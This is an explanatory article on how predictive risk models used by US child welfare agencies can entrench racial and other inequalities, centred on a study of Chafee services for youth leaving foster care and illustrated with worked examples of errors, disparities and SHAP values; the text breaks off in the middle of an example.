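# How predictive models used to allocate child welfare services can entrench existing inequalities

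## How child welfare services are allocated and what a prediction adds

Public child welfare agencies look into reports of child abuse and neglect, help families whose children may be at risk, and place children in foster care when a court orders their removal from home. In the United States, states and counties run these agencies, partly with federal money. Because no agency has the staff to investigate every report or the budget to help every family, each must decide which children, families or areas receive help, oversight or investigation. These decisions are called service allocation.

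Over the past decade, some agencies have begun using predictive risk models to help make that choice. These models use administrative records to estimate the chance of a future event, such as a child's removal from home, and staff see the estimate when they decide. Supporters expect more consistent and better-informed decisions. Critics respond that the records reflect what agencies did in the past, and that American agencies have removed Black and Native American children from their homes at much higher rates than white children. A model fitted to such records may repeat or widen that disparity.

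### From a report to leaving care

A case usually starts with a report to a hotline. In 2023, professionals who meet children through their work made 70.9 percent of reports, and relatives, neighbours and others made the rest, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. US agencies received about 4.37 million reports, which federal statistics call referrals, in fiscal year 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal report of that name.

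Rationing begins at the hotline, where a worker can screen in a referral, which means accepting it for investigation, or screen it out. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway, a federal information service, workers commonly screen out referrals that contain too little information to follow up or describe a situation outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. Agencies screened in 47.1 percent of referrals in 2024, down from 57.6 percent in 2017.

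An investigator then visits the home, speaks to teachers and relatives, and may gather medical information. Pennsylvania law allows 60 days for this (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The investigator and a supervisor decide whether to open a case, which can lead to monitoring by a social worker, voluntary or mandatory services, or, with a court order, the child's removal. Many states also have a gentler track, called alternative response, in which a worker assesses the family and offers services without deciding whether maltreatment occurred.

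Agencies found 532,228 children to be victims of abuse or neglect in 2024. They recorded services for 296,738 of them, leaving more than two in five with no recorded service. These totals depend on agencies' decisions as well as on how much harm occurs. Child Welfare Monitor notes that Maine reported 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, and doubts that children in Maine suffer more than ten times as much maltreatment. States differ in how they define neglect, how much evidence they require and how many reports they screen out before an investigation.

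Foster care is the most drastic outcome. The Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard*, the federal foster care count, shows that 175,008 children entered care in fiscal year 2025 and 331,747 were in care at the end of it. Agencies recorded neglect as a circumstance in 55 percent of entries and physical abuse in 13 percent. Of the 169,927 who left care that year, 46 percent went back to their families and 26 percent were adopted. Another 9 percent, about 15,000 young people, were emancipated, meaning they left care as legal adults without a permanent family. Agencies also ration Chafee services, the federally funded help for older foster youth with the move to adult life, from mentoring to housing aid.

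Most young people would welcome a mentor or help with the rent, so a high score is a benefit when an agency uses it to allocate that kind of help. It is a burden when the agency uses it to decide whom to investigate, because an investigation can end with the loss of a child. If a model scores one group of families too low and the agency uses the scores to allocate mentoring places, that group loses help it should have had. If the agency uses them to choose investigations, the group is spared some visits, but some of its children may go unprotected.

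In practice the two often occur together. A social worker who visits to offer support must usually also report any maltreatment they observe. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021), a survey for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), raises this point about voluntary programmes. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) studied caseworkers' notes at an agency in the Midwest and concluded that the system itself posed a risk to families, because caseworkers watched parents closely and parents had little say in decisions.

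### How a predictive risk model is made

A model's builders start from records of past cases, often linking child welfare files to data from courts, jails and health services. They choose a target, which is the outcome the model will predict. Agencies care about harm or need, but no database records either directly, so the builders use a proxy target. This is a recorded outcome that stands in for harm or need, such as placement in foster care within two years. Samant and colleagues compare it with criminal justice tools that predict whether the police will arrest someone rather than whether that person will commit a crime.

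Next the builders choose the factors the model will use to predict the target, such as the child's age and the number of earlier reports on the family. They divide the past cases into a training set and a test set. A computer program uses the training set to find the weights or rules that best link the factors to the target. The builders then apply those weights or rules to the test set, which the program has not used, and compare the predictions with what happened. Yan, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *A computational social science approach to understanding predictors of Chafee service receipt*, liken this to teaching a class and then setting an exam. Without the test, a model that had only fitted chance patterns in its training data would look better than it is.

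The model estimates a probability for each new case, which many agencies convert to a simple score. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, shows its hotline staff a number from 1 to 20. An agency may also set a threshold above which it takes some action by default, such as opening an investigation. Lowering the threshold catches more children who are in danger, but it also sends investigators to more families where no child is in danger. How to balance these effects is a policy question that more data cannot settle.

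Most agencies still use an older kind of tool, a questionnaire in which the worker's answers carry fixed weights. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) calls these manual tools slow, prone to error and barely predictive. ACF may not be impartial, since it is now paying states to try the alternative, but its claim about accuracy can be checked on a test set.

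Models also differ in how they combine factors. A basic linear regression gives each factor one fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose an invented county has four equally large groups of children, divided by age and by whether anyone has reported the family before. Among children under five, the removal rate is 30 percent for those with an earlier report and 10 percent for those without one. Among older children, it is 10 percent with or without an earlier report. The linear regression that fits these data best starts at 5 percent, adds 10 points if the child is under five, and adds 10 points if there is an earlier report.

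| Group of children | Actual removal rate | Linear regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five, earlier report | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Under five, no earlier report | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Five or over, earlier report | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Five or over, no earlier report | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The regression predicts the wrong rate for all four groups because it spreads the effect of an earlier report over all children, including older children, for whom it has no effect. A decision tree divides the cases in steps. Here it would split them by age, then split only the under-fives by earlier report, and predict the average rate in each resulting group. An ensemble combines many trees. In one common type, gradient boosted trees, the program adds small trees one after another and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Such models are non-linear, meaning that the effect of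 one factor can depend on its own level and on other factors. A statistician could fix the regression by adding a term for young children with an earlier report, but would have to suspect in advance that this combination mattered, and a few dozen factors yield thousands of combinations.

A more flexible model does not always predict better. Yan and colleagues describe a competition, organised by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and others, to predict life outcomes for children in a long-running American study. None of the dozens of complex entries consistently beat a simple regression on four variables. Flexibility also does not correct a flawed target. If the 30 percent in the invented county came from one office's habit of removing young children from families it already knew, the tree would reproduce that habit more exactly than the regression would.

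### How many agencies use the tools

In the fullest count so far, from 2021, Samant and colleagues found that agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools, and that agencies in at least 11 of those states were using them. They counted a state even if only one of its counties qualified. They left out weighted questionnaires. The best known of these, Structured Decision Making, was in use in 34 states and the District.

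Later figures are incomplete and hard to reconcile. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) lists Illinois, Los Angeles County and, from June 2022, Oregon as places that had shut down their programmes. But StateScoop's December 2025 article *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* names Oregon and Los Angeles County among the adopters. It also reports that 21 state and local agencies attended a federal meeting on the subject that month, and that only four of the states represented (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had counties using the models. Idaho was planning a statewide launch for March 2026.

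In May 2026, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for agencies willing to test predictive analytics, and by mid-August it had chosen ten jurisdictions: eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that the three-year projects are due to start on September 30, 2026. Some will sort hotline calls, and others will deal with foster placements or paperwork. Only a handful of agencies had adopted the technology by then, according to StateScoop, but any state can already claim federal reimbursement for half of certain costs.

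### Racial disparities and the dispute over their causes

A disparity is a difference between groups in how often they receive a decision or service, whatever the cause. Racial disparities in American child welfare are large. About a third of all US children come into contact with the child protection system before turning 18, and Black children are 88 percent more likely than white children to face an investigation, according to research cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues. *Racial Discrimination in Child Protection* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) reports that ten percent of Black children spend time in foster care, twice the white rate.

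The Children's Bureau figures for fiscal year 2025 show a similar pattern. Foster care entries per 1,000 children in each group were 6.81 for American Indian or Alaska Native children, 3.87 for Black children, 2.04 for white children and 1.74 for Hispanic children. The gaps are wider among children in care on a given day, with rates of 13.36 per 1,000 for American Indian or Alaska Native children, 7.35 for Black children and 3.50 for white children. Longer stays for Black and American Indian or Alaska Native children than for white children would widen the gaps in this way.

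Researchers dispute why the gaps exist. Brett Drake and colleagues argue that much of the difference reflects real differences in risk. In a 2011 study, which Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise, Drake's group found that racial gaps in confirmed child abuse largely matched the gaps in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth. Caseworker bias could inflate counts of abuse but would not affect how many babies are born prematurely, so the match suggests that the same conditions contribute to both. Poverty is the obvious candidate. In 2021, Drake and colleagues reviewed the evidence linking it to maltreatment, and recent work suggests that the link is causal. When researchers compare families with similar incomes, the racial gaps in referrals and foster care shrink, and in some studies they reverse.

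This is good evidence that bias does not explain the whole gap, but weaker evidence that bias is absent. Two gaps of similar size may have different causes, and several older studies found that doctors were more likely to report suspected abuse when the child was Black and more likely to miss it when the child was white.

A sharper test compares children with the same underlying risk or need. Any difference that remains between them is an unwarranted disparity. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) estimated this disparity from more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations in Michigan. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to children who were removed, so the economists used the fact that the agency assigned calls to screeners, and cases to investigators, more or less at random. Strict and lenient workers therefore handled similar families,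 and the later histories of children whom lenient workers left at home help to estimate what would have happened to the removed children had they stayed.

Calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of that disparity and investigators for the rest. The absolute difference is small because few investigations end in placement. The group's other 2023 paper estimated it at 1.7 percentage points among investigated children. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) found a disparity in the same direction in national data.

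The disparity in Michigan was concentrated in cases where future maltreatment was likely, so it can't be read simply as needless removal of Black children. Baron and colleagues suggest that the system may instead be failing white children by leaving them in dangerous homes. Evidence of later maltreatment also has to come largely from official records, and if people report Black families more readily for the same conduct, the true unwarranted disparity is larger than the estimate.

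Both positions can be partly right. Poverty can raise the risk of maltreatment in Black families while screeners and investigators also treat families at equal risk differently by race. This makes modeling difficult, because the record of a placement does not show how much of the decision was due to danger and how much to the family's race.

### Three ways inequality can enter a model

A model can entrench inequality through the outcome it predicts. If it predicts placement in foster care, and agencies have placed Black children more readily than white children at equal risk, then accurate predictions will reflect that unequal treatment. When agencies act on the scores, they can also create new records that reflect it, which Samant and colleagues describe as a feedback loop.

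A model can make much the same predictions without race in its data as with it, because other factors are correlated with race. Living in a certain postcode, having a parent with an arrest record or having a history of receiving public benefits can each be more common in one racial group than another, and the model can use these factors in combination.

Finally, errors can differ between groups. The usual summary is the mean error, the average of prediction minus actual value in a group. If it is below zero for a group receiving services, allocating services by the model's predictions would give that group less than it received. The mean error can be close to zero for the whole population but well below zero for a small group, because the small group's cases have little effect on the overall average.

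## Young people leaving foster care: a model of who gets services, and its errors by race

Most predictive tools in child welfare sort hotline calls, and few deal with young people who are about to leave foster care and need help with rent, college or finding work. Yan and colleagues, computer scientists and social work researchers then at the University at Buffalo, used national records to model who gets this help. Their study circulated as a preprint in 2021 and appeared in a journal in 2024. They worked out which racial groups would gain and lose if an agency used the model to allocate services, though they did not propose that any agency do so.

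### The Chafee programme and its records

Congress created the Chafee programme in 1999. It provides $143 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *John H. Chafee Foster Care Program for Successful Transition to Adulthood* (2026). The federal government divides the money among states by their share of children in foster care, and each state must provide a 20 percent match. Young people qualify if they are in care at 14 or older, and many who have left care still qualify until they are 21, or 23 in some states. States decide what to offer and to whom, within broad limits. For example, they may spend no more than 30 percent of the money on housing and food for those aged 18 and over. A separate fund pays for college vouchers of up to $5,000 a year.

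More than 102,000 people aged 14 or older were in foster care in September 2025. The main fund comes to about $1,400 for each of them, and less if the count includes those who have left care but still qualify. One analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites estimated that less than a quarter of eligible people aged 14 to 21 received any of these services in fiscal year 2021. But federal money can't be the only constraint, because states left about 5 percent of it unspent each year from 2019 to 2022. There is little good evidence on how much the services help, so it is hard to estimate what a young person loses by not receiving one.

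States that take Chafee money must report their services to the National Youth in Transition Database (NYTD), which sorts them into 15 types. A second federal dataset, AFCARS, records the age, race, reasons for removal, type of placement and other details of every child in foster care. Yan and colleagues linked the two datasets through an anonymous identifier in both.

They started with 687,368 records for fiscal year 2018. They kept only young people aged 14 to 22 who had spent at least six months of the year in care; this age group received more than 98 percent of all services. They dropped North Carolina and Puerto Rico, which had no services data in NYTD that year, and a few thousand incomplete records. That left 80,714 people. Of these, 54 percent received no services in 2018, while a quarter received about 80 percent of the services.

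The models had to predict how many different types of service each person received. Yan and colleagues ran every test on three versions of this count:

- All services, from 0 to 14. They left out special education because schools decide who gets it.
- Financial services, from 0 to 4: supervised independent living, help with room and board, help with education costs, and other financial help.
- Academic and employment services, from 0 to 9, including tutoring, career preparation, budgeting classes and mentoring.

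Counting services is a crude way to measure help. "Career preparation" can mean a five-minute talk on professionalism or months of support with finding and keeping a job, and NYTD records both in the same way. Agencies also differ in how many services they record for similar work. The count gives a person's first and eleventh services equal weight.

To predict these counts, the researchers used 61 factors, nearly everything in the two datasets. The factors included race, sex, age, state, how urban the county was, the reasons for removal, disabilities, the number of past placements, and how many services the person had received in 2017. The researchers left out foster parents' demographics. Early versions of the models had given those details implausible weight, perhaps because states code them differently for young people who no longer live with a foster family.

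### Ten models, from simple averages to boosted trees

Six of the ten models are very simple, and Yan and colleagues included them as a standard for the others to beat. One predicts that each person will receive as many services in 2018 as in 2017, or none if they were not in care in 2017. The other five use averages from the training data:

- the average for everyone;
- the average for people of the same age;
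- the average for people of the same age and race;
- the average for people of the same age, race and type of county, from large metropolitan area to remote rural area;
- the average for people of the same age and state.

The model with age, race and type of county predicts that a 17-year-old Hispanic girl in a large city will receive the average number of services that 17-year-old Hispanic youth in large cities received. The most detailed breakdown in *Receipt of independent living services among older youth in foster care* (Okpych, 2015), the first widely cited study of the NYTD data, used these same three characteristics, so the model represents what researchers already knew.

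Two regressions, one ordinary linear and one negative binomial, use the full set of factors. The negative binomial regression is designed for counts. It never predicts fewer than zero services, and it allows for data in which most people receive none and a few receive many. The researchers gave it a separate term for each combination of age and state.

The last two models use decision trees. The random forest builds 1,000 trees, each on a different random sample of the training data, and averages their predictions. The other model uses gradient boosted trees. The researchers took its settings from earlier work and did not tune them to these data, so a tuned version might be somewhat more accurate.

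They compared the models by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the 80,714 people at random into ten groups of about 8,000, fitted each model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. Every person therefore has a prediction from a model that was not fitted on their record, and the spread between the ten rounds shows how much the results depend on chance.

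Their measure of accuracy was the root mean squared error (RMSE). If yᵢ is the number of services person i received, ŷᵢ is the prediction and N is the number of people, then

RMSE = √( Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / N )

Squaring makes every error positive and gives large errors more weight. Suppose a model's predictions for four people are off by 1, 1, 1 and 5 services. The average error is 2, but the RMSE is the square root of 28/4, or about 2.6.

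### How much the complex models gained

The boosted trees were the most accurate, with an RMSE of 2.18 for all services, 0.55 for financial services and 1.74 for academic and employment services. RMSE gives extra weight to large errors, so the average error for all services was probably smaller than 2.18, although Yan and colleagues describe the predictions as within 2.18 services of the truth on average. Even so, an RMSE of 2.18 is large when more than half of the people received no services.

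For all services, the boosted trees were 25.5 percent more accurate than the averages by age, race and type of county, which implies an error of about 2.9 for the averages. The trees were 26.1 percent more accurate for financial services and 19.4 percent more accurate for academic and employment services.

Most of this advantage came from data on how many services each person had received in 2017. When the researchers removed that data, the average advantage over the simple baselines fell from around 20 percent to around 5 percent, and the complex models did only slightly better than averages by age and state.

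The 25.5 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of what non-linear modelling adds. It compares a flexible model using 61 factors with averages using three, and those three don't include state or past services. The two regressions are a fairer comparison because they use the same information as the flexible model. The tree models beat them too, but the paper shows the margin only in a chart.

The accuracy figures also come from an easier task than an agency would face. Some of the 61 factors describe 2018, the same year as the services. For instance, a person's 2018 placement can be supervised independent living, which is also one of the services counted. An agency planning next year's services would not have that information yet. The training and test cases also come from the same year, whereas a working model has to predict a later year, when budgets and rules may have changed.

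Later studies give a better idea of how much flexible models improve predictions when the data stay the same. The study least favourable to these models is *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the prediction competition that Matthew Salganik and others had organised. The team, which includes Salganik, used the same survey of American families. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, from school suspensions to household income, using data collected between birth and age nine, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They then compared the best method for each outcome with a regression on a single factor.

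They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than predicting the average for everyone. The median R² of the best methods was 0.03, and their median gain over the single-factor regression was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was only 0.06. For 31 percent of outcomes, the single-factor regression did better than the supposedly best method.

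Those results come from 2,121 families and a six-year forecast. Child welfare agencies often have far more cases and predict only months ahead, and Cantrell and colleagues expect that flexible models may gain more from large administrative datasets. Two studies of such data support this, though the gains are modest. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024) used 173,044 Danish child protection referrals to predict whether the authorities would remove the child within four months. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* (Gorham, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) used data on 31,518 children in two mostly rural Ohio counties to predict whether each child would enter care outside the home within a year. All the children had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people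 on low incomes.

Both teams compared gradient boosted trees with LASSO, a form of regression that drops factors that add little to the prediction. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to a randomly chosen child who was not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

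| Data | LASSO regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Gorham and colleagues, without race as a factor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gorham and colleagues, with race as a factor | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Rosholm and colleagues, information caseworkers can see | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Rosholm and colleagues, full national registers | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Rosholm and colleagues, full registers, children with no earlier contact | 0.84 | 0.90 |

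The trees gain two or three points for most children. The gain looks larger for Danish children whom the authorities had not dealt with before. This makes sense because the model has no record of past services for these children and has to combine weaker predictors. But fewer than 1 percent of them were removed, just over a hundred in the test data, so the estimate is imprecise.

Like Yan and colleagues, the Danish study found that most of the predictive information comes from a family's history with the agency. A regression on seven factors reached an AUC of about 0.82. Six of the factors concerned earlier referrals, services or removals, and the seventh was whether the child lived with a parent. An agency that already has a decent regression should not expect much more accuracy from boosted trees, and it would still need to check how the remaining errors differ between groups.

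### Errors by race

RMSE can't answer that question, because squaring hides the direction of an error. A model that predicts one service too many for everyone in a group has the same RMSE as one that predicts one too few. Yan and colleagues therefore calculated the mean error separately for each racial or ethnic group:

Mean error = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ) / N

N is the number of people in the group. If an agency used a model with a mean error of −0.1 for a group to allocate services, that group would lose one service for every ten people.

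For the boosted trees, the mean error was significantly lower for non-Hispanic Black youth than for non-Hispanic white youth on all three outcomes. It was also lower for Hispanic youth on two of the three. If an agency allocated services using the boosted trees, the most accurate model in the study, white youth would gain relative to Black youth, and usually relative to Hispanic youth, compared with what each group had received before. Neither the averages by age, race and type of county nor the negative binomial regression, which used many more factors than the averages, showed this pattern.

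The model's 61 factors included race, so a lack of information on race did not cause the tilt. Yan and colleagues do not establish what caused it.

The difference in the model's errors by race is probably small. The researchers call the model "slightly miscalibrated" and plot the mean errors, but do not give figures for them in the text. With 80,714 people, even a small difference between groups can be statistically significant. The researchers judged that the miscalibration would not change their conclusions about which factors matter, but would be a problem in a model that allocated services, because each error would then give someone more or less help.

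Whether a lower mean error widens a gap depends on which group received more services in the first place. In the 2011–12 data that Okpych analysed, Black youth were the least likely to receive any service. If that was still true in 2018, the boosted trees would have put them further behind. But Hispanic youth had been among the most likely to receive at least one service. If they were still ahead of white youth in 2018, a lower mean error would have reduced or reversed that lead.

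### Reproducing a gap and widening it

Mean error compares predictions with what people received in the past, and that allocation may itself have been unfair, so it doesn't show that the simple averages are fairer than the boosted trees.

The average errors show no systematic over- or underprediction by race, for an arithmetical reason. If a model predicts the average for everyone in a group, its errors cancel out exactly, so the mean error is zero in the training data and close to zero in new data unless the group is very small. A least-squares linear regression has the same property for any group that has its own term. If its predictions for Black youth were too low on average, raising the weight on the term for Black youth would reduce the squared error, so the fitting procedure would already have raised it. This holds only approximately for a negative binomial regression.

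In an invented example, a state has 10,000 young people in care. Group A has 7,500 members, who received an average of 2.0 services last year, and Group B has 2,500, who received an average of 1.6. The state is considering three models. The "group averages" model predicts each group's actual average. The "tilted" model predicts an average of 2.05 services for Group A and 1.45 for Group B. The "same for all" model predicts the overall average, 1.9, for everyone.

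| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Mean error for A | Mean error for B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Tilted | 2.05 | 1.45 | +0.05 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| Same for all | 1.90 | 1.90 | −0.10 | +0.30 | 0 |

Each of the three models allocates 19,000 services, so its mean error for the whole population is zero. The gap under any model equals the old gap plus the difference between the two groups' mean errors. For the tilted model that is 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.60, which is half again as large as the old gap, and 375 services have moved from Group B to Group A.

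The group averages model reproduces the gap of 0.4, so it moves no services between the groups. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on how much help each group needs. If the two groups have equal needs, the gap is an unwarranted disparity, and a model with a mean error of zero would preserve it indefinitely. If Group B needs less help, the gap may be reasonable, and giving everyone 1.9 services would leave some of Group A short. NYTD has no measure of need, and Yan and colleagues point out that receiving a service depends partly on whether a young person already has a connection to an agency that offers it or can refer them. Their results can therefore show that a model would shift services from one group to another, but not what a fair allocation would be.

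Boosted trees can end up like the tilted model because fitting them does not force the errors to cancel within each racial group. A tree sorts people into small groups by the factors that most reduce the total error, such as age or last year's services, and applies one correction to everyone in each group. If a group contains both Black and white youth, the correction can be a little too low for the Black youth and a little too high for the white youth. Later trees can split by race to remove the remaining error, but only when that split reduces the total error more than any other available split.

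A small tilt has almost no effect on total error. Suppose the tilted model in the example had an RMSE of 2.18, the same as the boosted trees. Removing the tilt, by adding 0.15 to each prediction for Group B and subtracting 0.05 from each one for Group A, would lower the RMSE only to about 2.178. No one who judged the model by its accuracy would notice the difference, even though the tilt had moved 375 services from one group to the other.

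By the same arithmetic, fixing this kind of tilt doesn't reduce accuracy. Yan and colleagues cite 2021 research by Rodolfa and others to support the view that developers who prioritize equity from the start can avoid such inequalities and keep accuracy high. But the simple correction in the example requires the agency to adjust predictions openly by race, which it may be unwilling or unable to do. The correction would also only restore the old gap of 0.4.

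A complex model can have a smaller racial gap in accuracy than a simpler one. In the Ohio study, Gorham and colleagues compared how well each model ranked Black children and white children, looking only at thresholds that would wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of the children who stayed at home. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the regression without race scored 0.536 for Black children and 0.567 for white children, a statistically significant difference. The more complex model, boosted trees without race, scored 0.575 for Black children and 0.574 for white children. Adding race to the regression narrowed its gap.

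This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because only 43 of the Black children in the data entered care, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Across all possible thresholds, every model, including the boosted trees, tended to predict better for white children.

The Ohio result is also compatible with that of Yan and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Gorham's team tested whether a model ranks the children within each racial group correctly, while mean error measures whether the predictions for a group are too high or too low overall. Subtracting 0.15 from every prediction for Group B would not change the order within the group or its ranking score, but the group would lose services. An agency that helps the highest scorers on a single list needs both tests, because a group whose members are ranked correctly but scored too low will still be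 underrepresented at the top.

Which groups an agency checks also matters. Yan and colleagues report mean errors only by race and ethnicity, and only for some groups. Their averages by age, race and type of county do not predict too many or too few services for any racial group overall, because race is one of the factors. State is not a factor, so they would predict too many services for young people in states that provide few, and too few in states that provide many. An agency that checks errors only by race could therefore miss a model that shifts services from one state to another, or from girls to boys.

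## What that model relied on: past services, state, sex and urban residence

Earlier researchers had found that some groups of young people received more Chafee services than others. Okpych studied 131,204 people aged 16 to 21 who spent at least 90 days in foster care in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Of these, 50.2 percent received at least one type of service, and those who did received 4.6 types on average.

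| Group | Received at least one service | Average number of types, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 53.5% | 2.50 |
| Young men | 47.4% | 2.13 |
| Multiracial | 58.6% | 2.82 |
| Hispanic | 54.8% | 2.44 |
| White | 50.3% | 2.43 |
| Black | 46.8% | 1.99 |
| Metropolitan area of a million people or more | 48.7% | 2.11 |
| Rural area | 52.8% | 2.72 |

The gap between the sexes was widest for help with education costs, which 21.9 percent of women and 14.7 percent of men aged 18 and over received. Young women in foster care are more likely than young men to go to college and less likely to go to jail, so more of them can use this help.

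About 71 percent of Black youth lived in the largest metropolitan areas, compared with 43 percent of other youth. Outside these areas, Black and white youth were about equally likely to receive a service (51.1 and 51.4 percent). Inside them, the share was 6.0 points lower for Black youth and 3.2 points lower for white youth. But when Okpych adjusted for type of county, the difference in the odds of receiving a service between Black youth and others shrank by only about a tenth. New York reported no usable data for those years, so the figures exclude the country's largest city.

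Chor, Petras and Pérez (2018), in *Youth Subgroups who Receive John F. Chafee Foster Care Independence Program Services*, looked at combinations of services instead. They found three groups among 68,057 first-time recipients. Roughly 20 percent received many services, 30 percent received a few, and 50 percent received only academic support or an assessment of their readiness to live independently. Age and education helped to predict a person's group, as did whether the state served people aged 18 or over.

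The later estimate that less than a quarter of eligible people received a service in 2021 looks much lower. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Fostering Youth Transitions 2023* (2023) counted 102,296 recipients that year among 444,348 eligible people. In *Foster Care* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted at least 103,000 recipients in fiscal year 2022. The newer estimate covers everyone eligible, including many who have left care and are hard to reach, while Okpych counted only people still in care, over as much as two years, so the figures are not evidence that provision has halved since 2012.

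### How to calculate a SHAP value

Averages like these cover one or two characteristics at a time. Yan and colleagues wanted to know which of their 61 factors mattered when a model could use all of them together. In a simple regression, the weights show this, but boosted trees have no single weight for each factor, so the team used SHAP values, which estimate how much one factor moved a model's prediction for one person.

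The calculation starts from the model's average prediction for everyone. It then adds the facts about one person, one at a time, and records how far each fact moves the prediction. Because the order can matter, it repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. (With 61 factors there are far too many orders to try, so the software uses shortcuts.)

Suppose a model uses only age and whether the person received any services last year, and the four possible groups are equally large.

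| | Services last year | None last year |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or over | 5 | 1 |
| Under 17 | 2 | 0 |

The average prediction is 2, but the model predicts 5 for a 17-year-old who received services last year. If age comes first, the prediction rises from 2 to 3, the average for the older groups, and last year's services then raise it from 3 to 5. If last year's services come first, they raise the prediction from 2 to 3.5, and age then raises it from 3.5 to 5. The SHAP value for last year's services is the average of 2 and 1.5, which is 1.75. For age, it is the average of 1 and 1.5, which is 1.25. The two values add up to 3, the difference between this person's prediction and the average.

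A 17-year-old who received no services last year has a SHAP value of −1.75 for last year's services and 0.75 for age. Age adds less for this person than for the 17-year-old who did receive services, because in this model age matters more for people who already receive help.

To rank factors across a whole population, researchers usually average the size of each factor's contributions, ignoring the plus and minus signs. In the example, this gives 1.5 for last year's services and 1.0 for age, so last year's services affect the model's predictions more. With the signs included, both averages would be zero.

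### What moved the predictions

The number of services a person received in 2017, their age and their state accounted for most of the boosted trees' predictive power. Each extra service in 2017 was associated with about one extra predicted service in 2018. Being under 17 lowered the prediction by roughly 0.3 to 0.9 services compared with being over 17, depending on which services the model counted.

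About 70 percent of the factors changed the predicted number of services by an average of 0.01 or less. Even at the 99th percentile, their effects were almost zero. These factors included every recorded reason for removal, so the prediction was practically the same whether a young person had entered care because of sexual abuse, a parent's drug use or a parent's death. Yan and colleagues accept that they may have missed some real effects, but think it unlikely that another method would find these factors important.

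A few other factors had small effects on the predicted total:

| Factor | Average change in predicted services |
|---|---|
| Placement in supervised independent living | +0.39 |
| Long-term foster care as the goal of the case | +0.20 |
| Female | +0.11 |
| Living in a metropolitan area | about −0.1 |
| No case goal on file | −0.23 |
| No placement type on file | −0.30 |
| Recorded as having run away | −0.41 |

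For financial services, the effect of being female was only 0.03, and living in a metropolitan area had no effect. One possible reason for the urban difference is that some states divide money for room and board equally among counties, whatever their population. Yan and colleagues suggest that states may distribute staff similarly, which would leave each young person in a populous county with less attention. Okpych had earlier suggested that big cities may have more services but even more young people competing for each place.

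The journal article is inconsistent about the top three factors. Its abstract lists age, time in care and state, which it says "explain almost all variability in service receipt." Its text lists services in the previous year, age and state, and describes the effect of time in care as limited. The abstract's list probably comes from the 2021 preprint by Yan and colleagues. The preprint's abstract lists the same three factors, but its text lists four, including both time in care and the previous year's services. The text of the journal article fits the results better, since accuracy fell sharply without the 2017 service counts. The claim about variability is too strong. The three factors account for most of what the model could predict, but its predictions still had a root mean squared error of 2.18 services.

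The gap in services between young women and young men may be larger than the small SHAP value for sex suggests. In Okpych's data, women received 0.37 more types of service than men. If a similar gap existed in 2017 and each past service adds about one to the prediction, nearly all of the gap would reappear in the 2018 predictions. The SHAP calculation would attribute most of it to past services and little to sex. The same could happen with race, which Yan and colleagues do not name among the factors with small but clear effects. A SHAP value near zero for race would therefore not show that a model treats racial groups alike. To find out, an agency would have to compare the predictions and errors for each group.

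SHAP values describe how a model arrives at its predictions, but they can't show what causes young people to receive services. For example, SHAP values for Yan and colleagues' early models would have shown foster parents' demographics as important. That would have described the models correctly, even if they gave weight to those demographics only because of how states filled in the forms.

### How last year's services carry over

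Services were concentrated even among the young people who received any in 2018. A quarter of the population received about 80 percent of all services, and people in that quarter averaged more than three times as many services each as the other recipients.

Combined with the strong effect of past services, this led Yan and colleagues to describe a "rich get richer" effect. An example shows what would happen if an agency allocated services by such a model. Dana and Kim are both 17 and live in the same state, where people of their age receive 1.5 services on average. Last year Dana received three and Kim received none. Suppose the model's prediction for each of them is

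prediction = 1.5 + c × (last year's services − 1.5)

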